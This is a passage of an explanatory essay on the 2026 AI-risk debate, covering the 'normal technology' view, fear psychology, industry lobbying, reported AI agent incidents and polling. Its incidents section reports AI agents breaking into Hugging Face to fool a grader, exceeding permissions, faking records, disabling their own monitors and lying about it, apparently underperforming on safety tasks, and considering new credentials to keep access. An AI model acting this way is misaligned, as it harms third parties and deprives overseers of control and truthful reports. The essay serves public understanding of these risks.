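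The most developed alternative to fear comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean trivial. They reject the habit, common among both optimists and pessimists, of thinking of AI as a separate and possibly superintelligent species.

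Their argument depends on the gap between what a model can do and what it changes in practice. A model may pass a medical exam years before hospitals have tested it, bought it, retrained their staff and settled who is to blame when it makes a mistake. In Mounk's 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said these bottlenecks would spread AI's effects, good and bad, over decades. He called existential threats a valid worry and was glad that people were researching them. But if change is slow, governments will have time to see and correct problems, and the argument that proof will come too late is much weaker. The original essay recommended making society more resilient, and warned that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

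This argument's weak point is that an AI agent can cause harm even if the economy is slow to adopt AI. A hospital may need ten years to make good use of AI, but an agent can break into its computers without its cooperation. The incidents of 2026 were of this kind, and Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September with a second long essay, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*.

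Narayanan and Kapoor describe two hostile readings of the break-in at Hugging Face. People in AI safety saw a failure of alignment, meaning that the agents' aims did not match what their developers wanted, and expected worse as agents became more capable. Security specialists saw a company that had skipped basic precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree with both. They write that OpenAI did not protect itself adequately and that known methods would have prevented the incident. But they also write that controlling AI agents is still an unsolved problem, and that companies and researchers need to invest in better methods because the known ones will not be enough for more capable agents.

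Their remedies involve more law than the word "normal" might suggest. They want policymakers to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do. They also want standards for how AI companies organise themselves, which they describe as a way to "pace the frontier", the phrase Amodei used. They say new evidence has changed their views on AI safety, and they now differ fairly little from moderate supporters of early action. They still disagree with people who want a ban, because they are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up with capability.

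Others are more skeptical of talk of machines in revolt. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful word that treats software as human, which makes for good headlines but obscures the real issues. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two long-standing critics of environmental alarm, takes its title from the term for estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. It finds little evidence that the agents at Hugging Face acted of their own volition, but adds that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. That concession matters for the law because the owner of a crippled network suffers the same loss whether or not the agent responsible had anything like a will.

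### A frightening danger can still be real

Probability neglect and cascades can explain why people believe something, but finding out whether it is true requires looking at the evidence. A woman who is terrified of a lump in her breast may have cancer, and a doctor who sends her home with an explanation of how fear distorts judgment has not examined the lump. The same objection applies to every argument about psychology in this debate.

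Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge that availability campaigns often do good by "overcoming public torpor" about long-ignored problems. Sunstein has also warned about underreaction. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, an article for *The New Republic*, he wrote that the availability heuristic can be "the solution, not the problem", because people protect themselves better when they remember cases that went wrong. People who have not seen a flood for some time often let their insurance lapse. On this view, a country that had never experienced an AI disaster might fear one too little.

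The philosopher Huw Price (2024) goes further in *Big bang, low bar*, arguing that the worse a possible failure would be, the more unlikely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He recalls the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers at the booster rocket supplier had warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. The night before the launch, they argued against it for hours, and a NASA official said he was "appalled" by their recommendation. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of one disaster in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the real figure at about one in 100.

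Price concludes that the burden of proof falls more heavily on people who dismiss the danger from AI, and that they need to be extremely sure because everyone could die if they are wrong. He anticipates the objection that this standard would forbid almost anything, since a person can always invent a large enough disaster. He replies that AI researchers give probabilities that are "very far from tiny", and that the warnings come from leading scientists in the field.

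This is a good reply to anyone who wants to drop the subject, but it gives a legislator little guidance. The *Challenger* engineers had designed the rocket, knew which part would fail and asked only for a delay until the weather warmed up. AI researchers cannot yet point to the part that will fail, and some of them ask for a ban with no end date. Price's principle justifies spending time and money on finding out how serious the danger is. Whether it also justifies a particular law depends on the law's drawbacks and on whether the law would work.

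### Whether talk of doom hides present harms

The critics who expect fear to produce the wrong law argue that politicians, journalists and the public have limited attention, and that stories about extinction draw it away from people AI is hurting now. Many of them don't object to strict regulation. In a widely read June 2023 editorial, *Nature*'s editors urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" and compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand.

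The harms they have in mind are well documented. A company's software may reject qualified applicants because it learned from biased records, and the applicants may never find out why. A law that requires tests for loss of control in the largest models would not help them. If the legislature spends a year on that law and then moves on, the applicants lose their chance at a law that would.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to human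 existence, another read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and the fourth read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style the same across topics.

Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. If doom stories distract people from immediate harms, those who read about extinction should have rated these harms lower than the group that read nothing did.

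On the whole, headlines about extinction did not distract people from AI's immediate harms. In the first and third experiments, the headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first, they also slightly raised ratings of its capacity for immediate harm. In every group in the third experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and rated their impact about equally.

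In the second experiment, however, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, this drop fell just short of statistical significance (an adjusted P of 0.051, against the usual cutoff of 0.05). A larger third experiment found no such drop, so the second result may have been chance. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* is less careful, citing the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

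The experiments refute the idea that a person has a fixed stock of worry, so that reading about extinction leaves less for job losses or bias. They are much weaker evidence about institutions. A survey respondent can rate two dangers as serious without choosing between them, but a committee has limited time for hearings and a regulator has a limited number of inspectors. Five headlines are also little exposure compared with years of coverage, and all three experiments took place before the incidents of 2026. Testing the claim about lawmaking would require comparing how legislatures and agencies divided their time and budgets before and after the extinction warnings.

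The EU's AI Act is one counterexample, because it covers both uses such as hiring and the most capable general-purpose models. Price also argues that the two kinds of danger are connected, because decisions about AI now limit people's later choices. An agency that learned to inspect hiring software would have some of the staff and legal powers it needed to inspect a frontier model.

### Who gains from the fear

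The *Nature* editorial also said that the warnings serve the industry. A company that warns its product might end the world implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. According to the editorial, this image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating AI companies.

Andreessen and other investors make a nearly opposite charge, that the largest companies spread fear to get regulation. In a 2023 essay, Andreessen borrowed a theory from the economist Bruce Yandle about American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers quietly did too because they could sell more when the shops were shut. In Andreessen's version, sincere safety campaigners are the Baptists and the heads of large AI companies are the bootleggers.

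If a law cost every developer $20 million a year in tests and paperwork, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend a thousandth of it on compliance, while a start-up with $10 million would have to close, leaving the large company with one fewer competitor. That would happen only if the law covered the start-up, and many recent proposals exempt small firms. One example is the FRONTIER Act, which Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, discusses in *AI #179 Part 2*. The bill's full licensing scheme, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend dangerous work, applies only to companies with very large revenue and spending on AI. The first analysis of the bill that Mowshowitz saw conceded that it would not "kill open source", the practice of publishing models for anyone to download and alter, but still judged the bill awful because a regulator could later move the thresholds.

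The same bill would permanently stop states from enforcing their own rules in this area, which is another way a company could gain from regulation. A developer might accept moderate federal duties to avoid stricter state ones, and its support would look like concern for safety.

The companies disagree with one another about regulation, so neither charge fits their record neatly. Anthropic endorsed California's Senate Bill 53 in 2025, and New Humanist names it as a large company that favours more regulation. OpenAI had opposed Senate Bill 1047 a year earlier, although Sam Altman had signed the extinction statement, and New Humanist says that intense lobbying by OpenAI and industry groups helped to defeat the bill. The magazine also cites a 2025 investigation by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which found that industry pressure had weakened the EU's Code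 of Practice. This opposition makes little sense if the big developers wanted regulation to shut out their rivals.

Political spending in the United States is also hard to reconcile with the idea of an industry united behind fear-driven regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in January 2026 that it had raised $125 million in 2025. It campaigns against separate state AI laws and for a single, lighter national framework. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million, about a sixth of that amount, to Public First Action, which supports politicians who favour AI safeguards. These sums cover only two organisations early in an election year and leave out ordinary lobbying.

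They do not prove that Anthropic's motives are pure. A company that has already promised to admit outside evaluators would pay little extra under a law that required them, while its rivals would have to catch up. A reputation for safety might also help it sell more to cautious customers. Breakthrough Journal notes that some people read the developers' own warnings as a reason to take the danger seriously, while others read them as an excuse to slow down spending that has become hard to sustain. A company's response to a proposed duty that would cost it more than it costs its competitors is a better test than its motives.

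## Whether AI systems have escaped human control

People who want early action see the AI incidents of 2026 as the first signs of machines slipping out of control, while people who distrust that fear blame careless companies for the same incidents. The two sides often misunderstand each other because they use "out of control" for events that differ greatly in seriousness. Sorting these events into three grades helps avoid that confusion.

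The mildest loss of control is overreach, in which an AI agent does something outside its task or permissions, such as deleting a folder that nobody asked it to touch. An escape is more serious, because the agent gets out of the closed environment where its developer is testing or training it and acts on other systems. In a lasting loss of control, people know what a system is doing and try to stop it, but they fail and have no clear way to regain control. One example would be an agent that copied itself to computers its developer could not find and kept running there for months.

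Developers reported many cases of overreach and several escapes in 2026. No incident that had become public by December amounted to lasting loss of control, but people disagree about whether the escapes make that outcome more likely. The best-documented escape is the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The fullest accounts are OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published on 26 August. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had written and done.

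In early July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, without internet access.

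Some of the tasks were impossible. The test's designers estimate that agents cannot break into 30% to 40% of the target programs through the specified flaw, and OpenAI says no model has ever solved 198 of the tasks. Agents stuck on these looked for other ways to pass. On 8 July, one of them left a request for help on an internal service that the agents shared. Others found it and replied, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were using the service as a message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 had joined and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The 198 unsolved tasks accounted for 93% of the tasks they discussed.

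The agents divided up the work. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and some recipients passed parts of the work on to others. Recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their computing budgets and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. The agents also developed a rule that any of them could veto a plan, though one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead.

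On 10 July, an agent posted working Hugging Face logins to the board. Early the next day, the same agent extracted data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others stopped their own work to join in. More than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board took part, and METR puts the total at about 700. By that afternoon they were running their own commands on Hugging Face's systems. Less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several parts of its network. They also downloaded four private collections of the company's code.

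California sued OpenAI in November over this and other incidents. In its complaint, the state says there were about 17,600 hostile actions over two and a half days and that Hugging Face's security team needed two weeks to deal with the consequences, according to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*.

About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use with more safeguards.

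### Why the agents attacked

The evidence on motive is the reasoning that each agent wrote out as it worked. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, which show that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the correct flags. They held off submitting the flags because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated grader would check how they got each one. So they set out to fool the grader, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked. OpenAI's account differs slightly, emphasising the search for ready-made solutions.

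The agents broke into another company to get around a grader of that kind, but OpenAI was not using one. They could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

Neither investigation found that the agents meant to harm Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and that it behaved somewhat cautiously (Fortune, 2026). This fits Wiener's warning about badly chosen goals better than it fits a rebellion.

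METR reports that agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because it would help the other agents. At least a fifth of the agents in METR's sample showed a clear interest in altering the record of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, though the ones METR found were small tests. Agents that explained why they wanted to alter these records were trying to deceive the automated grader, not people.

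METR acknowledges limits to how far these findings can be trusted. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the reading. They caught the model making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could also remove confidential material before publication, although METR says the text notes any important removals.

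### How it ended

OpenAI did not knowingly stop the attack. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same time. METR does not know why, but suspects an outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected.

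OpenAI discovered its role while investigating a separate problem. On 19 July, an alert led its security staff to agents that had taken administrator control of part of OpenAI's own computing systems. The staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July the two companies concluded that they were probably looking at the same incident. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests that day and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

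OpenAI had missed earlier chances. Agents in training had been leaving one another messages since May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity that month. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run but decided they did not need to stop the run. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator access to the shared service. It took the service offline, repaired it and restarted the tests on 7 July, but a new message board appeared the next day.

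Whether the break-in was a loss of control depends on the definition. The agents plainly acted against OpenAI's wishes. OpenAI could stop them once it knew what they were doing, but it did not know for twelve days, and its off switch was no use until then, as Wiener had warned. The break-in would probably count under the EU's Code of Practice. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report* is stricter and probably excludes it, because OpenAI had a clear way to regain control and used it.

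### Other incidents in 2026

Agents from Anthropic, as well as OpenAI, have escaped. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 computer systems. Agents from other companies have also improvised message boards, and METR cites an incident report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

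An OpenAI agent got past the controls on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics and opened non-public files, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026). Investigators found no patient records among them.

On 20 September, another OpenAI research model escaped a restricted training environment. OpenAI had strengthened its defences after July, but Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) reports that the upgrades were not enough. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) says that a kill switch failed, which would be more worrying than the escape. But OpenAI contained the incident and paused training. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models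 cut off from the internet. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, including two it rated "critical" that had taken months to discover, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). That same month, two agents weakened the tools that OpenAI uses to catch misbehaviour. NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors* reports that one agent had been told not to send messages on a workplace chat app and took this as permission to switch off security alerts. The other removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer that it had not.

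In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran the scripts, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

In December, the AI search company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent that was looking for the company's cloud credentials, and related attacks succeeded at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026). If a criminal set the agent to work, the attack was misuse rather than an escape from human control, even if the agent needed little supervision.

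Counts of such incidents vary with the definition. California claims in its lawsuit that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" at OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI replies that every large developer faces these risks and that the suit singles out one company. Manifold Security, a cybersecurity company, has listed 59 public incidents across the industry between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents caused harm their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that companies took a median of 70 days to disclose these incidents and fully explained the cause of only 24%.

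A failure rate can't be calculated from these totals, because nobody has published how many times agents did similar work without trouble. The long delays in disclosure also make it less reassuring that no lasting loss of control has been reported, since the public might not yet know about one that began in October.

### Early signs or poor security

Poor security largely explains how the July agents got as far as they did. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) treats the response to those warnings as the main failure. If the staff on call had stopped the test on 27 June and kept it off until they understood the message board, the break-in probably wouldn't have happened.

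OpenAI calls the episode an "outlier scenario" that required an unlikely combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. It repeated the test with the software and instructions it uses for its public products, and found that the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold. These experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in the result. A hundredfold drop may also be too small when a developer runs tens of thousands of agents at once. It would reduce 700 attackers to seven, and the message board began with a single request for help.

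The research model learned some of what it did in July during training. This helps explain why the agents tried to break into another company, something security failures do not explain. When OpenAI reviewed the training, it found that the model had sometimes earned rewards for solving tasks by tampering with its surroundings. During one training run, attempts to probe off-limits systems became more common, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply. OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

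The autumn cases make it harder to blame everything on badly designed tests, because the agents that disabled their monitors were doing ordinary coding jobs, not impossible hacking tasks. Researchers also gave matching coding tasks to GPT-6 Astra, the model behind the agent that removed its own monitor, and presented some as safety research and others as work on making AI more capable. It met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria on the safety tasks and 16% on the others. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who took this as a sign that it was time "to back off". But Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, said they had no evidence of a deliberate strategy. He thought the model might find such tasks suspicious and avoid refusing them openly.

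Experts disagree about what these incidents mean. In February 2026, before any of them became public, Bengio and colleagues wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control in the strict sense, but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. They also found that experts differed widely on how likely loss of control was. The estimates of catastrophe that New Humanist collected are even older.

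Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. He pointed out that OpenAI's agents had taken over a large part of the company's computing systems, and warned that something similar could happen in financial markets. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence and said it might be the last. Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on OpenAI's poor precautions.

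These views differ less than they seem to. Russell describes events that people stopped, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that the agents did what OpenAI wanted. They disagree mainly about whether precautions will keep up as models improve. The evidence from 2026 supports the claim that developers cannot yet reliably keep agents within their limits, but it does not show that people are losing the ability to stop them.

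### What would settle the question

A useful test would remove the conditions that OpenAI blames. Researchers could give agents solvable tasks in a secure environment with every safeguard switched on, and see whether they still attack other systems. If the attacks stopped, that would support the security reading, but if newer models continued them, the problem would lie in how developers train the models. METR's investigation did not cover whether the July agents would have done something worse under other conditions, or how their behaviour arose in training. METR wants independent investigators to answer both questions, among others, after such incidents, according to The Decoder.

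Deceiving people is more serious than cheating on a test by fooling an automated grader, because an agent that hides its actions from people is harder to stop. In July, the agents that tampered with their records were trying to fool the grader, but METR also describes an agent that used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and labelled the change as harmless. In October, the agent that had removed its monitor gave a false account to a person. OpenAI says it does not know whether its models were overzealous in following instructions or tend to avoid monitoring. Repeated trials would help to separate these explanations if the agents could gain nothing from avoiding a monitor except freedom from oversight.

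The clearest sign of danger would be an agent that tried to keep running after people had found it and told it to stop. The July transcripts contain a little evidence on this. When Hugging Face cut off access, one agent considered creating a new credential for another service, found it lacked the necessary access and decided to wait. A more capable agent might have succeeded in creating the credential.

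## What the public fears and what moves those fears

Most Americans polled in autumn 2026 thought AI might threaten humanity. Far fewer rated that danger as high or ranked uncontrollable AI above their other worries about AI. About as many people had thought AI might threaten humanity in 2023, three years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The clearest change after the break-in was that more people wanted politicians to make AI a priority.

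### How many people are afraid

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many wanted it to protect workers.

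Three other polls included questions about human survival. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on 30 September. Politico's pollsters questioned 2,064 adults on 13–15 September, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos questioned 2,545 adults on 9–13 October, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

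| Poll | Answer | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Quinnipiac | Very concerned | 38% |
| Politico | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Politico | A significant risk, or almost certain | 37% |
| ABC News | A high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% |

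The shares in the three polls range from 33% to 73%, mostly because the pollsters counted different levels of concern. When only the strongest answers are counted, the range is 33% to 38%. Roughly a third of Americans see AI as a grave danger to humanity, and about another third see it as a lesser one.

More people see a high risk of less exotic harms. In the ABC News poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62% that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it. *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, reports that when asked which worried them more, voters leaned towards economic disruption over AI falling out of human control.

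Many people also see AI as a bigger problem for society than for individuals. A University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025 found that 48.6% thought AI was very or extremely risky for society, while 34.7% thought it was that risky for the average American. A year later, 57% told ABC News and its partners that AI was bad for society, and 49% said it was bad for them personally.

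Voters in both parties share these fears, though they are more common among Democrats. In Politico's poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's. The gap was wider in AP-NORC's poll, where about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast.

### What the wording changes

Two of Quinnipiac's results look contradictory. Although 73% of adults were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, only 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents harming humanity, while 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm.

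The first question concerns a single danger, so people can say yes to it and still worry about others. The second makes people rank two dangers, so someone worried about both can name only one as the greater. At least 40% of Americans (73 minus 33) are concerned about human survival but did not name autonomous agents as their greater worry.

The first question also covers misuse, since AI could threaten human survival if terrorists used it to design a virus. Someone who feared only misuse would say yes to the first question and choose human users in the second. So the 73% figure is good evidence of concern about catastrophe, but a campaigner who cites it as support for rules on loss of control is claiming too much.

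Other pollsters group the dangers together. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 44% of Americans put safety and security among their top two concerns about AI, ahead of the economy and society at 35% each. But that category included cyberattacks, scams and dangerous weapons as well as AI threatening humanity, so the result doesn't show how many people were worried about uncontrollable AI.

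Wording also affects what people seem to want done, and support for a pause seems to shrink when people can choose something milder. Politico's pollsters asked people to choose between pausing development, because AI is already good enough, and continuing it for the benefits. Respondents chose the pause by 48% to 31%. Quinnipiac offered four choices, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

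People still favour caution when the question mentions a downside. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten voters in a December 2025 Fox News poll preferred careful development to rapid progress that would keep the United States ahead of countries like China. Neither question asked people to give up anything personally, such as a cheaper service or a pay rise.

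### Whether the incidents changed opinion

The best test of whether the summer's incidents changed people's minds is a question asked both before and after them. Quinnipiac asked one in March and September 2026. In September, 53% of adults thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, which Quinnipiac described as "little changed" from March.

Opinion about the pace of development also seems to have been steady, although the evidence comes from different pollsters. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of adults held that view in February. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) cites an Economist/YouGov poll that put the figure at 71% in May. AP-NORC's figure in September was 64%. Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did, while nearly everyone chose one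 of AP-NORC's three answers. That difference could hide a small change in either direction, but there is no sign of a surge.

The fear of extinction was also widespread before any AI agent had broken into another company. In July 2023, the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours a cautious approach, commissioned a YouGov poll of 1,001 voters. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that three in four Democrats and Republicans said AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and that 72% of voters wanted to slow its development. The totals are similar to Quinnipiac's, but the questions were worded differently, so they do not prove that opinion stayed the same.

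General attitudes to AI had already been getting worse, partly because of concern about jobs. By March 2026, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% in April 2025, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. But the share of adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life barely changed, from 50% in June 2025 to 52% in late June 2026, according to Pew Research Center (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation found that the share of people who said AI made them worried had fallen over three years, to about four in ten.

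Opinion moved more clearly on how urgent the issue is. Navigator Research repeatedly asked Americans to pick the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share who included AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. By then, AI was level with crime and taxes but far behind inflation (61%). Support for more regulation of AI rose much less over the same period, from 60% to 66%.

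Most of the rise in AI's priority came after August, when OpenAI and METR published their reports on the break-in. But Dario Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier and the bill to ban superintelligence followed in September, so people heard about all of these within a few weeks. Navigator's figures cannot separate the effect of the incidents from that of the warnings.

### Dread and the unknown

People often fear a new technology more than its death toll would suggest. The psychologist Paul Slovic tried to explain why by asking people to rate hazards on many characteristics, such as how new and how deadly each one was, and whether people chose to be exposed to it. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), he reported that many of these ratings were correlated, and that two broad dimensions captured most of the pattern.

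Slovic called the first dimension dread. A hazard scores high on dread if people feel they cannot control it, if it could kill many at once, or if it falls on people who did not choose it. A hazard scores high on the second dimension, the unknown, if it is new, hard to observe, slow to show its effects or poorly understood by scientists. In Slovic's data, microwave ovens seemed unfamiliar but not dreadful, while nuclear reactor accidents scored high on both dimensions. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted it strictly regulated. Experts' risk ratings followed expected yearly deaths more closely.

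Uncontrollable AI seems likely to score high on both of Slovic's factors, dread and unknown risk. His idea of dread includes a lack of control, and even the people who build AI models cannot fully explain how the models work. If so, his theory would predict strong public demand for regulation, even though AI has not killed large numbers of people.

Slovic also explained why a small accident can cause great alarm. A train crash may kill many people without changing how people think about trains, because they already understand the danger. A minor accident in a poorly understood technology can worry them much more if they take it as a sign of worse to come. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, but someone who sees AI as poorly understood could reasonably treat it as information about what more capable agents might do.

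Slovic took a more charitable view of public fear than Sunstein did in his account of probability neglect. He thought ordinary people also cared about things that death counts leave out, such as whether those who bear a risk agreed to it and whether they share in the benefits. A person can therefore object to companies risking everyone's future without misjudging the odds.

Slovic's map does not include today's AI, and adding it would require asking people to rate AI in the same way as other hazards. The nearest recent evidence is in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, where Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked people how risky and how unpredictable they thought AI was. Those who found it more unpredictable more strongly preferred safety over innovation, which fits Slovic's second dimension. But a general rating of riskiness is a poor measure of dread, so the first dimension remains largely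 untested for AI.

### What people choose in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg mainly wanted to find out what people would choose if they could not have everything. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries, with at least 2,000 in each. Respondents compared pairs of invented plans for regulating AI in workplaces, policing or warfare and picked the one they preferred. Each plan put safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or technology companies, and worked at the national or international level. The researchers varied these features to measure how much each one changed a plan's chances of being chosen, a method called a conjoint experiment.

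People chose safety-first plans roughly 56% of the time and innovation-first plans roughly 44% of the time. This 12-point gap was about four times the effect of either of the other features. On average, people rated even the less popular kinds of plan above the midpoint of a seven-point scale, so most seemed to prefer an imperfect plan to none.

The countries differed more on who should regulate than on whether safety should come first:

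| Country | Safety or innovation | Government or companies | National or international |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| United States | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |
| Brazil | Safety, less strongly | Companies, slightly | International |
| South Africa | Safety, less strongly | No clear preference | International |
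| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| China | Leaned towards safety, but not significantly | Government | National |

These results matter for the argument about China because any agreement to slow down together would need the two countries that lead in AI, and those are the ones where people did not favour international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people's views reflect their country's competitive position. People in China and India may also care less about safety because they expect more economic growth from AI.

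The preference for safety was also stronger among people who thought AI was risky or likely to affect them personally. Being on the left or the right made no difference. People with high incomes, university educations and professional jobs cared somewhat less about safety than everyone else, and most legislators and their advisers come from that group.

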